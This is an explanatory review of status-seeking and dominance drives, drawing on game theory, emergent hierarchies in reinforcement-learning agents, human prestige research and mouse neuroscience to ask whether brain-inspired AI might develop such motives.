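# Status-seeking and dominance drives in populations of brain-inspired AI

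## What do status, dominance and brain-inspired AI mean?

Status-seeking is the pursuit of rank or admiration in a group. People seek status, and hens, fish, elephants and primates form pecking orders. Whether artificial minds would do the same is an open question. It is a fairly practical one because several well-funded groups now want to build artificial intelligence (AI) on the principles of the brain. No AI yet reproduces both the way a brain learns and the motives that drive it, so the available evidence comes from animals and people, game theory, and experiments with simpler artificial agents.

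In the simplest case, two agents reach the same piece of food, and one presses its claim while the other backs off. They meet every day for a hundred days, and the same agent backs off each time.

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this encounter into a game for software agents. They used Chicken, a classic of game theory, in which each player chooses "hawk" (press the claim) or "dove" (yield) without knowing what the other will do. These are the points for the player choosing the row:

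| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 0 | −2 |
| **Hawk** | 5 | −10 |

An agent facing a hawk loses 2 points if it yields and 10 if it fights, so it does better to yield. Against a dove, it earns 5 points by pressing its claim and nothing by yielding. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which each player's choice is fixed. In both, one agent presses its claim and the other yields, but the payoffs don't determine which agent takes which role.

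Settled roles help the pair as a whole. When neither player can predict the other and each plays hawk 5 times in 13 (the mix at which neither can do better by changing), each loses about 0.77 points per round on average. In a settled pair, one agent gains 5 and the other loses 2, an average gain of 1.5. The agent that always yields does worse than it did without settled roles, but it keeps yielding because it would lose even more by fighting a committed hawk.

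The experiment put agents in populations of six and paired them at random. Pairs settled into fixed roles even though the agents saw only which opponent they faced and got no points for outranking anyone.

The log of those hundred days fits at least three explanations of why the loser yields. The agents may have an innate drive for rank, a built-in reward signal that fires when they come out on top. In that case, both want to win, and the weaker one backs off because it expects to lose. Rank may instead be a learned goal: nothing in the agents rewards rank as such, but being on top has brought food so often that they have come to seek it. Or yielding may be a convention, like driving on the left, where each agent has a habit about whom to give way to and neither values being above the other. A convention is enough to explain what Rachum and colleagues saw. Their agents learned how to treat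 each particular opponent.

These explanations lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Once the food is gone, agents with an innate drive keep competing, and agents with a learned goal may continue for a while, depending on how they learn. Agents with only a convention have nothing left to compete over. Among strangers they would have to form new habits, but they would not seek out others to outrank. A status motive, in the strict sense of pursuing rank or admiration even when it brings nothing else, requires either an innate drive or a learned goal that persists without its original benefit.

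### The vocabulary of rank

Status is a position in a group that brings deference or access to resources, however the holder gained it. Sociologists often define it more narrowly. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, follows them in defining status as a position that results from accumulated esteem, honor and respect. This narrower definition fits an admired surgeon well but fits poorly for a playground bully who always gets the good swing, even though the bully has status in the wider sense.

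Dominance, the bully's kind of status, is gained through force, threat or coercion. Prestige, the surgeon's kind, is status that others grant freely because they value someone's skill, knowledge or conduct. A colleague whom everyone consults about spreadsheets has prestige, even though nobody fears her. Many positions mix the two. A head chef may both cook superbly and shout, and the kitchen staff might not be able to say which they defer to.

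A dominance hierarchy is a stable pattern in which some members of a group regularly yield to others, as when one household cat always eats first and another always waits. The study of such patterns began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's work on the pecking order of captive chickens. Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness toward an opponent as the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk. A pair has a dominance relationship if the two agents' shares differ by more than a threshold, set at 0.55, so shares of 80% and 20% would count but 70% and 30% would not. Drawing an arrow from the dominant to the subordinate agent in every pair (15 arrows for six agents) gives the hierarchy. It may be a straight line from top to bottom, but it can also contain loops, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

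The same paper counts corporate chains of command as dominance hierarchies, which stretches the word, since most employees follow instructions because of a contract and an organizational chart rather than a threat. Barkett distinguishes formal hierarchies, which have titles and reporting lines, from informal ones, which don't need to be announced. When strangers work on a task together, differences in who talks can appear within minutes, and members then largely agree on who ranks where. Assertive speakers gain status in groups whose work needs little coordination, but tentative speakers do better when the work needs a lot.

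Social comparison means judging one's own outcome or ability against that of others. For example, a worker may be pleased with a 3 percent raise until she hears that a colleague got 5 percent. Positional competition is competition for something whose value depends on having more of it than others have. When the front row at a concert stands up to see better, everyone behind has to stand too, and nobody ends up with a better view than before. Social comparison and positional competition often occur together, but they don't have to. Two trading programs can compete for the faster connection to an exchange without having anything like envy.

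### How a learner comes to value something

The difference between an innate drive and a learned goal can be explained in terms of reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from a score called the reward. The reward function is the part of the system that computes the reward from what happens. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, and it starts out more or less random in a system that learns from scratch. Many systems also learn values, which are estimates of how much reward a situation is likely to lead to. As the system learns, it repeats actions that turn out better than expected more often and adjusts its estimates to match experience.

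A simple version of the value update fits on one line:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Suppose that the top place in a group always comes with food worth 1 point. An agent that knows nothing about the top place values it at 0. Its estimate rises to 0.1 after it has held the place once, 0.19 after twice, and about 0.88 after twenty times. Reaching the top place is now a learned goal, which the agent will work towards although its reward function contains nothing about rank.

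Suppose the food then stops. If the agent keeps taking the top place and keeps learning, its estimate drops to about 0.11 after twenty more rounds, and its ambition fades. If the agent also has an innate drive, in the form of a built-in reward of 0.2 for being on top, the estimate falls only to 0.2, so the agent still values the top place long after the food has stopped. Real learners don't always follow this pattern. A network whose training has ended keeps its old estimate indefinitely, and an agent that stops visiting the top place never learns that the payoff has changed.

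Fuller versions of the rule also count the value of the next situation. Value then spreads backward, from food to the top place, from the top place to winning a fight, and perhaps from winning to merely looking strong. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the bracketed term in the formula, which is the gap between what the learner got and what it expected.

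### A learning part and a part that supplies rewards

If the brain does something like reinforcement learning, it needs a reward function. In *Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain according to whether a region learns from scratch. He argues that more than 90 percent of the brain's volume does, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he calls this the Learning Subsystem. Its output is "random garbage" early in life and gradually becomes useful with experience. He proposes that the reward function sits in the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the Steering Subsystem. The genome largely fixes this subsystem's wiring. It runs reflexes such as goosebumps, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

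On this account, a human and a squirrel can have roughly similar learning machinery but live very different lives because their rewards differ. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it gets.

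In this scheme, innate drives are components of the reward function. An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, develops from innate drives combined with a great deal of learned content. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt or popularity, which makes a built-in reward for status hard to construct. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. The sting depends on concepts the listener learned during life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold them. Byrnes thinks that humans nevertheless evolved a drive to feel liked or admired. He treats this drive as close to status-seeking but distinct from it, and later developed it into a proposal called Approval Reward.

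The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but calls it far from validated in its details. It cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if these areas held many species-specific instructions. But reflexes and the regulation of the body would also require specialized cells, so the finding is stronger evidence that these areas are mostly hardwired than that they contain any particular list of social rewards.

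### What counts as brain-inspired AI

Brain-inspired AI borrows the brain's learning methods, and perhaps some of its drives, without copying a particular brain. DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2013 was an early success. It learned partly by replaying past experience, as the hippocampus appears to do, and partly from errors in predicted reward. It had no social drives, and its reward came from the games.

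Whole brain emulation is a different project, which would reproduce one person's brain in enough detail to behave as that person does. The emulation would inherit the person's ambition and envy along with their memories, whether or not anyone understood them. Nobody is close to building one. A Stanford project with a related aim plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

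Language models are less like the brain. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further, often with reinforcement learning. Human writing is full of bosses, experts and deferential juniors, and Barkett argues that a model trained on it may reproduce such patterns. A language model that defers to a "senior expert" may just be continuing a familiar kind of text. Such deference would be closer to a convention than to a drive, though reinforcement learning could in principle give a language model learned goals as well.

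The programmers of a brain-inspired AI have to write its reward function, and they can put almost anything in it. Byrnes thinks general intelligence probably requires a few drives, and curiosity is his main candidate. He counts the desire for status, sympathy, guilt and jealousy among the human drives it doesn't require. He also expects programmers to invent drives that no animal has had, such as a reward for a growing bank balance, because that is the obvious way to get useful work out of a machine.

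His main evidence that social drives are optional is that high-functioning sociopaths plan and reason well with an unusual set of social instincts. This is decent evidence, and it shows that intelligence can do without the usual mix of social drives. But it doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent with none, because, as he half acknowledges, sociopaths still seem more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

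Even if Byrnes is right, leaving status out of the reward function removes only the innate drive. The machine can still learn to seek rank as a goal wherever rank brings something it is rewarded for. A convention can form under even weaker conditions, as the Chicken-playing agents showed.

### The state of research in 2026

Neuroscience and AI developed together and then separated. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo discusses the split and where the fields might meet again. Most AI research now focuses on scaling up transformers, which are the architecture behind language models and draw little from the brain.

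The alternative has nevertheless attracted funding. The Astera Institute, a research organization, hired the neuroscientist Doris Tsao to lead a program on how brains produce cognition, and Astera (2025) promised it more than $600 million over a decade. Two months later, McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced over $1 billion over the next decade for work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. George, who came from Google DeepMind, will lead a division studying how agents adapt continuously, work out which action earned a reward when feedback is sparse, and organize memory. McCaleb hopes for systems "more naturally aligned" with how people think, but does not name any social drive that anyone intends to build.

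Other projects look to the brain for different reasons. Flourish, a startup whose backers include Jeff Bezos, raised $500 million to reverse-engineer real neurons. The appeal is AI that runs on as little power as a laptop, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). In Shanghai, the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute opened a Spiking Intelligence Lab for brain-inspired models, according to Pandaily's *Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute Establishes Spiking Intelligence Lab* (2025).

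It is disputed whether any of this will lead to a general intelligence built like a brain. Byrnes expects it to, because he doubts that language models will reach general intelligence. Many AI researchers think that large enough language models will. According to Asterisk, if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could be sooner or later.

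## Why did animals and people evolve to compete for rank?

Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe was ten when he began recording which hens in a flock pecked which. He found that the pecks followed an order. Some hens, which he called despots, could peck all the others, while the hens at the bottom were pecked by all the rest. He published these observations in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research since then and reports that nearly all animal societies have some kind of dominance hierarchy. It also reports that loops, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, are rarer than expected by chance.

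Why some hens give way is harder to explain than why others dominate. A hen that leaves the grain to another goes hungry, and hungry hens raise fewer chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that animals limit their aggression because all-out fighting would endanger the species, but a rare animal without such restraint would get more food, leave more offspring and pass its lack of restraint on to them. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed an explanation that relied only on individual advantage. According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), their article became a focal point for the use of game theory in the field.

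### The Hawk-Dove game

The best-known model to come out of this work is the Hawk-Dove game, the biologists' version of Chicken. Hawks again press their claim and doves yield to them, but two doves no longer both leave empty-handed. They only threaten each other, and each has an even chance of ending up with the prize. Two hawks fight until one of them suffers an injury. Suppose that the prize is worth 4 points of reproductive success and an injury costs 10. These are the average payoffs for the animal choosing the row:

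| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 2 | 0 |
| **Hawk** | 4 | −3 |

The −3 is the average of winning 4 and losing 10.

In a population of doves, a single hawk earns 4 per meeting while the doves earn 2, so hawks spread. In a population of hawks, everyone averages −3 and a single dove earns 0, so doves spread. The mix settles where both do equally well. If p is the share of hawks, then:

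hawk's payoff = 4(1 − p) − 3p

dove's payoff = 2(1 − p)

The two averages are equal, at 1.2, when p is 0.4. Maynard Smith and Parker showed in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976) that the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, as long as the loss is larger. The result is the same whether 40 percent of the animals always play hawk or every animal plays hawk 40 percent of the time. Biologists call this an evolutionarily stable strategy because, once the whole population follows it, no rare alternative can do better.

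But a stable mix can still be wasteful. Two hawks meet in 16 percent of encounters, and one animal loses 10 points in each of their fights. This lowers the average score by 0.8 points per animal per meeting, from 2 to 1.2.

In the hawk-dove model, doves disappear if the prize is worth more than avoiding an injury. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. An animal with no other chance to reproduce gains nothing by protecting itself, and Leimar and McNamara conclude that the most important factor is how much a loser can still expect to reproduce.

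### Why an arbitrary difference can settle a contest

Most animals have more to lose than a honeybee queen, and they can do better than the 40 percent mix if they can settle in advance who yields. Suppose one animal reaches the resource first in each contest, and every animal follows the rule "attack if first, retreat if second". Each animal comes first about half the time, so it averages half of 4, or 2, and no animal gets injured.

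An animal that breaks the rule does worse than one that follows it. An animal that always attacks gets 4 when it comes first but −3 when it comes second, an average of 0.5. An animal that never attacks gets 2 on average when it comes first, because its opponent also holds back and each has an even chance of winning. It gets nothing when it comes second, so it averages 1 overall.

Being first matters only because both animals can tell who was first, so each can predict what the other will do. This calculation doesn't assume that the first arrival is stronger or hungrier, and the opposite rule, under which the latecomer wins, would be just as stable. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between two animals is completely unrelated to strength or to the value of the prize, but they argued that a difference far too small to decide a fight can still decide who backs down.

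There is little evidence for pure conventions in nature. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In an early experiment, N. B. Davies netted the owner of a patch and released him after another male had arrived. The new owner won every time, as the rule would predict. But later observers found that returning owners typically recaptured their patches. An experiment in a large outdoor cage also found that males persisted longer if they had recently met females nearby. Leimar and McNamara think that owners usually win because they fight better or have more to gain.

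In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) found a gap in the theory that animals avoid fights by respecting ownership. If animals can breed only on a territory, and territories last a long time and are rarely vacant, an intruder that respects ownership will almost certainly never breed. It therefore has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even against the odds. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It doesn't undermine a rule such as "the older animal wins", because a young loser can expect to be old one day. But if the lowest members of a pecking order could never breed, they should fight often. A peaceful pecking order has to give them some chance of breeding, perhaps through a smaller share of the breeding, a chance to move up or another group to join.

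### Strength and past wins

Rank in real hierarchies usually depends on a mix of ability, circumstance and luck. Strauss and colleagues cite body size in male elephant seals and the mother's rank in spotted hyenas. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that a moment's courage or luck often decided which hen became dominant.

Rivals can often compare their strength without a dangerous fight. Red deer males roar at each other, walk in parallel and then lock antlers, and the more tiring and dangerous stages tend to occur between rivals of similar ability. A clearly weaker animal can leave early, before either is exhausted or badly hurt.

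An animal's past results also affect its chances in a fight. *Winner and loser effects* (Yan, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined 168 effect sizes from fishes, insects, mammals and other groups. Animals that had won a fight won about two-thirds of their later fights, and animals that had lost one lost about two-thirds. Experiments that assigned the first win or loss at random, so that the earlier winners weren't simply the stronger animals, gave similar estimates. The experience itself therefore seems to make a difference.

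One explanation is that animals treat the result of each contest as evidence about their own ability, as Perkes and Laskowski propose in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (2025). Differences in ability aren't necessary, though. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes work by van Doorn and colleagues in which all the animals are equally able. In one stable outcome, earlier winners become more aggressive and earlier losers less so. In another, the loser takes the higher position. A past win can therefore serve as an arbitrary cue for rank, much like arriving first.

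*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) combines these factors in a simulation. Animals in groups of eight learn by reinforcement which others to challenge and which to submit to. Each animal inherits settings for how fast it learns, how much it generalizes from one opponent to another and how rewarding it finds aggression itself. Animals that breed pass these settings to their offspring, with occasional mutations, over thousands of generations.

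The simulation covered 12 cases that differed in how much reproduction depended on rank and how far the top ranks monopolized it. Hierarchies formed in all 12. Better fighters tended to rank higher, and the vast majority of pairs settled which animal was dominant in their first contest. When a larger share of breeding was open to animals of any rank, the animals evolved to drop out of contests more readily after losing.

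The inherited reward for aggression in the simulation is an innate drive whose size evolves. But the modelers built that drive in, so the result doesn't show that a hierarchy needs one. Hawk-Dove models explain animals' behavior but mostly not their motives. The evolutionary case for a status motive is that if high rank brings food and mates, selection should favor traits that help an animal reach it, and a liking for rank could be one of them. An animal can't learn to seek rank from its number of surviving offspring, because that result comes far too late to guide its behavior, but an immediate reward for winning could guide it instead.

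### Deference as payment for learning

People often defer to others for reasons that have little to do with fear. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that people evolved to defer to skilled people in return for the chance to learn from them. *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, 2010) sets out the theory and tests parts of it.

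The argument starts from the premise that learning to hunt by watching a good hunter is much easier than learning by trial and error. When people learn this way, those who copy the most skilled people learn more, so selection favors the ability to recognize skill. Skilled people are scarce, and learning from them requires spending time with them. Learners therefore compete for access and offer something in exchange, such as food or support in a quarrel. The expert loses little by accepting, because showing someone how to make an arrow doesn't make the expert's own arrows any worse.

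If this theory is right, people should seek out those they admire and avoid those they fear, and the skills that earn prestige should vary with what a group values. Adolescent boys, for example, may admire an athlete more than a scholar. Experts would also have a reason to be generous, because when they contribute to a shared project, the people who copy them are likely to contribute too. A bully who was generous would attract no imitators and might become less frightening.

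A weakness of the theory is that most of the findings Henrich and Gil-White used to support it were already known when they developed it. Cheng and colleagues, including Henrich, acknowledge that those findings may have shaped the theory and that the evidence may have been chosen selectively. New tests are therefore stronger evidence than the original review.

In one of these tests, 91 male university athletes from four teams each rated five teammates. Players whom others rated as dominant tended to describe themselves as aggressive and self-aggrandizing. Players with high prestige reported higher self-esteem and felt more accepted. A player's dominance did not predict his prestige. The paper also proposes that pride could motivate people to pursue status. In a separate survey of 191 undergraduates, arrogant pride correlated 0.48 with self-rated dominance, and pride in accomplishment correlated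 0.51 with self-rated prestige. Correlations between questionnaires can't show that pride drives anyone to seek rank, but they fit the idea that people can find both kinds of status rewarding.

### Do both routes lead to influence?

*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) studied influence directly in 191 students, divided into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if it scored well. Afterwards the members rated one another on fear, respect and influence. The researchers also compared each member's private ranking with the group's final one as a behavioral measure of influence.

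Influence as judged by the group correlated 0.68 with dominance and 0.57 with prestige. On the behavioral measure of influence, both correlations were 0.17. Dominance and prestige were again unrelated to each other. Group members liked the prestigious students but not the dominant ones. In a second study, eye tracking showed that people watching clips of the discussions gave more attention to dominant students and to prestigious students than to those low in both traits.

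The experiment is decent evidence that pushy people and respected people can both get their way in the same group. It is weaker evidence about fear, because the average dominance score was only 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and paid volunteers in a room could not threaten each other very seriously. The behavioral effect was also small. A student whose private ranking happened to be close to the group's average would have counted as influential without persuading anyone.

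Prestige seems to matter more the longer people know each other. Darwinian Business' *The rise and fall of the dominant leader* (2019) describes a study by Redhead and colleagues that followed student groups over a semester. Dominance brought status at first but lost this effect within weeks, while the effect of prestige grew. *Testing an Evo Psych theory outside of the lab* (Warren, 2019) reports that both dominance and prestige hierarchies also exist outside the laboratory, including in Cornish choirs and chess clubs.

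### Does status lead to more children?

Influence over a moon-survival list matters to evolution only if that kind of influence once affected reproduction. In animals, high rank usually goes with more offspring, though Strauss and colleagues note exceptions, and winning and keeping rank can also harm an animal. For people, the most useful evidence comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), which combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies. It focused on nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. It measured status by physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and reproductive success by measures including births, surviving children and number of wives.

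Men with higher status did better, with an average effect size of 0.19 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). This is about equal to a correlation of the same size, so status accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation between men. An advantage that small could still matter over many generations if the traits behind it were heritable.

The link is much weaker in humans than in other primates. A parallel analysis of rank and mating success in male nonhuman primates found an effect of 0.80 on the same scale, or a correlation of about 0.66. For mating success alone, the human figure was 0.20 in societies where men could have several wives and 0.13 in monogamous ones.

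Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no sign that status mattered less before farming, even though many foragers are strongly egalitarian. The effect of men's status on reproductive success was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools and 0.18 for farmers. It was 0.29 for herders, but that estimate is based on only 15 results. A broader comparison of 90 populations, *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, also found that reproductive inequality varied little with how people got their food. It suggests that norms favoring monogamy have held inequality down where wealth would otherwise have increased it.

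These are correlations, and most of the studies measured traits that tend to bring status rather than status itself. A strong, healthy man might have more children even if nobody deferred to him. Political influence is the closest of the four measures to actual status, and its effect was about the same as the others', which is somewhat reassuring. The analysis covered only men. According to Zeng, Cheng and Henrich's *Dominance in Humans*, the effects of status among women are more variable and less studied.

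Zeng and colleagues also used the data to compare the two routes to rank, taking physical formidability as a sign of dominance and hunting success as a sign of prestige. The effect on the number of surviving children was 0.18 for formidability and 0.30 for hunting success. The comparison is imperfect because groups often prefer bigger men as leaders for reasons other than fear.

### Can people still rise by coercion?

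Some researchers doubt that dominance matters much in humans. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff argued that people gain status by appearing competent, generous and committed to the group rather than by bullying. Durkee and colleagues (2020) asked people in a range of large-scale societies which traits bring social influence. When they controlled for the ability to benefit others, the ability to inflict harm had little or no effect.

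Zeng and colleagues reply that the question's wording biased the answers. The phrase "social influence" brings prestige to mind, and some translations used words for reputation or even prestige itself. Cheng and others reanalyzed the data and found that dominance had an important role, although even they found that prestige had a larger one. Cheng helped carry out the main tests of the two-route theory, so this is one side's account of the dispute.

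The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how foragers band together against people who try to dominate them. They begin with criticism and ridicule, and may go on to ostracism and, in extreme cases, execution. They also watch for early signs of dominance, such as giving orders or taking too much when food is shared. Language lets the weak plan together, and poisoned arrows let them kill a strong man at little risk. Marriage ties and gift exchange with other bands give them somewhere else to go. Under these conditions, leaders have to attract followers. Cheng points out in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that the "Big Man" of many small-scale societies has influence but no power to compel.

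All this limits what a would-be dominator can achieve, but it suggests that people still want to dominate, since a group that has to keep watching for bullies must have members who would like to be bullies. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that infants of 6 to 10 months expect bigger and stronger individuals to get their way, and that children as young as two form linear hierarchies. Physical aggression declines from the age of four or five, and prestige becomes more important as children adopt the norms around them. Even so, coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59 percent of the traditional societies in one ethnographic survey.

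The view that people gain rank through both dominance and prestige still holds, but prestige matters more in most human groups. Dominance works better where subordinates can't leave or can't band together, and where an institution gives someone power over others.

### The conditions that favored these motives

Five conditions made it worthwhile to compete for rank:

- The same individuals meet repeatedly. A settled relationship saves future fights only if there are future meetings.
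- Individuals can recognize one another, or at least read each other's rank. A hen has to know which hen beat her last time, whereas paper wasps can go by facial markings.
- Resources are scarce enough to be worth contesting but seldom worth dying for. With plenty for everyone there is nothing to yield, and when a single contest decides everything the likely result is a fight to the death.
- Other individuals hold useful knowledge that a learner can get more cheaply by copying. This condition favors prestige in particular, and it probably explains why prestige matters so much more in humans than in other animals.
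- Reproduction depends on rank. The first three conditions can produce a hierarchy within a single lifetime, and they did so among the Chicken-playing software agents, which never reproduced. For natural selection to build in a desire for rank, those who sought it had to leave more descendants.

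## How does the brain track rank and drive contests for it?

A low-ranking mouse that meets a higher-ranking one in a narrow passage usually backs up. It may remember that this opponent tends to win, give up pushing too soon, or not care much about ranking higher. Studies of rank in the brain often don't separate these possibilities, but knowing one's rank, persisting in a contest, and finding rank rewarding are different functions. Only the last would amount to a status motive, because an animal could know its rank exactly and push hard for food without finding rank itself rewarding.

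### The tube test

Much of the recent work on mice uses the tube test. Researchers train each mouse to walk through a clear plastic tube, then release two cagemates at opposite ends at the same time. The mouse that backs out or gets pushed out loses. Each mouse faces every other mouse in its cage, which makes six pairs in a cage of four. In *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation*, the tube was 30 cm long and 3.2 cm wide, training took about two days, and ranks counted as stable once the results had repeated for at least four days.

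Some laboratories simply count wins. Others borrow the Elo rating from chess, as De Paula Cunha Almeida, Cum and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal and Subcortical c-Fos Mapping of Reward Responses across Competitive and Social*, did for other kinds of contest. Each mouse starts at 1,000 points, and each contest changes its rating:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

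new rating = old rating + 20 × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two equally rated mice each have an expected result of 0.5, so the winner gains 10 points. A mouse rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76, so it gains about 5 points if it wins and drops about 15 if it loses. The rule has the same form as the value update in reinforcement learning, but researchers use it to score the mice, and nobody has shown that mice keep such a score themselves.

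The winner of a tube test gets no food, which makes the test attractive for studying rank itself. But a mouse's rank may depend on how researchers measure it. De Paula Cunha Almeida and colleagues ranked male mice in three ways: by who got a sweet drink, who left more urine marks, and who did more biting and chasing. Urine-mark rank correlated only 0.17 with getting the drink and 0.11 with aggression. The correlation between aggression and getting the drink was 0.45, just short of statistical significance.

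### How a run of wins changes the brain

In *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017) described the best-known circuit for persistence in these contests. They recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the mouse brain, during tube tests. Some neurons there fired in step with a mouse's moment-to-moment effort.

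To test whether this activity caused winning, the team used optogenetics. A virus made the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, and light from an optical fiber switched them on. With the light on, 80 to 90 percent of the treated mice immediately pushed out opponents they had previously yielded to, according to Scientific American's *Pinpointing the Brain's Motivation Switch*. Inhibiting the same area made mice lose just as quickly.

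Whether mice kept their new rank after the stimulation stopped depended on how many times they had won during it. About six wins during stimulation were enough for the new rank to last, and mice with fewer tended to return to their old rank.

Zhou and colleagues traced the lasting change to connections from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the prefrontal area. Using certain patterns of light to strengthen these connections for a long time raised a mouse's rank, and using other patterns to weaken them lowered it. This suggests a loop in which winning strengthens the connections, so the same input produces more prefrontal activity in the next contest and the mouse pushes harder. This circuit is one way a brain could produce the pattern Yan and colleagues found across species, that past winners tend to keep winning.

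The new rank also carried over to a different contest, in which cagemates competed for the single warm corner of an ice-cold floor. Mice that had risen in the tube test spent more time in the corner than they had before, even though the brain stimulation had stopped. Their testosterone had not changed, and they were no quicker to attack a newcomer to the cage.

Hailan Hu, who led the research, describes the effect as "perseverance, motivational drive, grit" in Zhejiang University's *The Secret of "Winner-Effect" revealed by ZJU Scientists* (2017). Helmut Kessels, a neurologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the winners learn to expect a win. These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching a mouse push. Suppose a win is worth 4 points to the mouse and the effort of pushing takes away 1. Pushing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above one in four.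 A mouse that expects to win one contest in ten should back off. If a run of wins raises that estimate to one in two, it should push, even though a win is still worth 4 points.

Stimulation might also make the mouse push harder by making winning more attractive or effort less of a deterrent. The experiment is strong evidence about persistence and fairly good evidence that the brain stores something about past results, but it doesn't show that mice enjoy being dominant.

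### Other pathways for persistence

The mice in Hu's laboratory had lived together, but Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, began with male strangers. They housed the mice alone, spent about a week putting them into one another's home cages, and then ran tube tests for another week. Rankings in the tube were stable after the home-cage encounters but unstable without them. Mice that were more defensive in those encounters tended to rank at the bottom, but neither a mouse's weight nor how often it attacked predicted its rank.

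Nelson and colleagues then looked for recently active neurons in 25 brain regions. The mediodorsal thalamus was more active in top-ranked mice than in bottom-ranked ones, which fits the earlier work. But part of the anterior cingulate cortex, behind the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, was less active in top-ranked mice. The thalamus excites inhibitory cells there, which quiet the area's main output cells. So in winners, activity rises in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and falls in this part of the cingulate. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the rise may encourage approach while the fall reduces the sense of threat, but they leave the details to later research.

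Destroying the mediodorsal thalamus before the mice had met prevented them from forming a stable hierarchy. Destroying it after a hierarchy had formed disrupted the ranks much less. Activating it made bottom-ranked mice win more often, but inhibiting it had no effect on high- or low-ranked mice. Inhibiting the inhibitory cells in the cingulate, however, made top-ranked mice start losing. The thalamus may therefore matter most while a hierarchy is forming, and the cingulate may have more control afterward.

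The gene for TRPM3, an ion channel that helps thalamic neurons fire, was also more active in top-ranked mice. Third-ranked mice did better in contests when given a drug that activates the channel. Nelson and colleagues did not determine whether the mice differed in the channel before they had ranks, so dominance could cause the difference as well as result from it.

A third pathway runs from the substantia nigra, in the midbrain, to the dorsal raphe nucleus, the brain's main source of serotonin. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata to the dorsal raphe*, recorded from this pathway's neurons in the substantia nigra. The neurons became more active when a mouse began to push an opponent or pushed back, but not when it walked through an empty tube, pushed a ball out of the tube or interacted with another mouse without competing.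 Stimulating the neurons raised a mouse's rank for at least four days. Inhibiting them with a drug lowered its rank for about eight hours, and most mice had recovered their old rank by the next day.

The ball is a useful control because it separates competition from physical effort. Stimulation didn't make mice better at pushing the ball or change their grip strength or aggression. But it made them move around more in an open arena, so some of the effect in the tube may come from greater general activity. The main stimulation experiment also used only eight treated mice.

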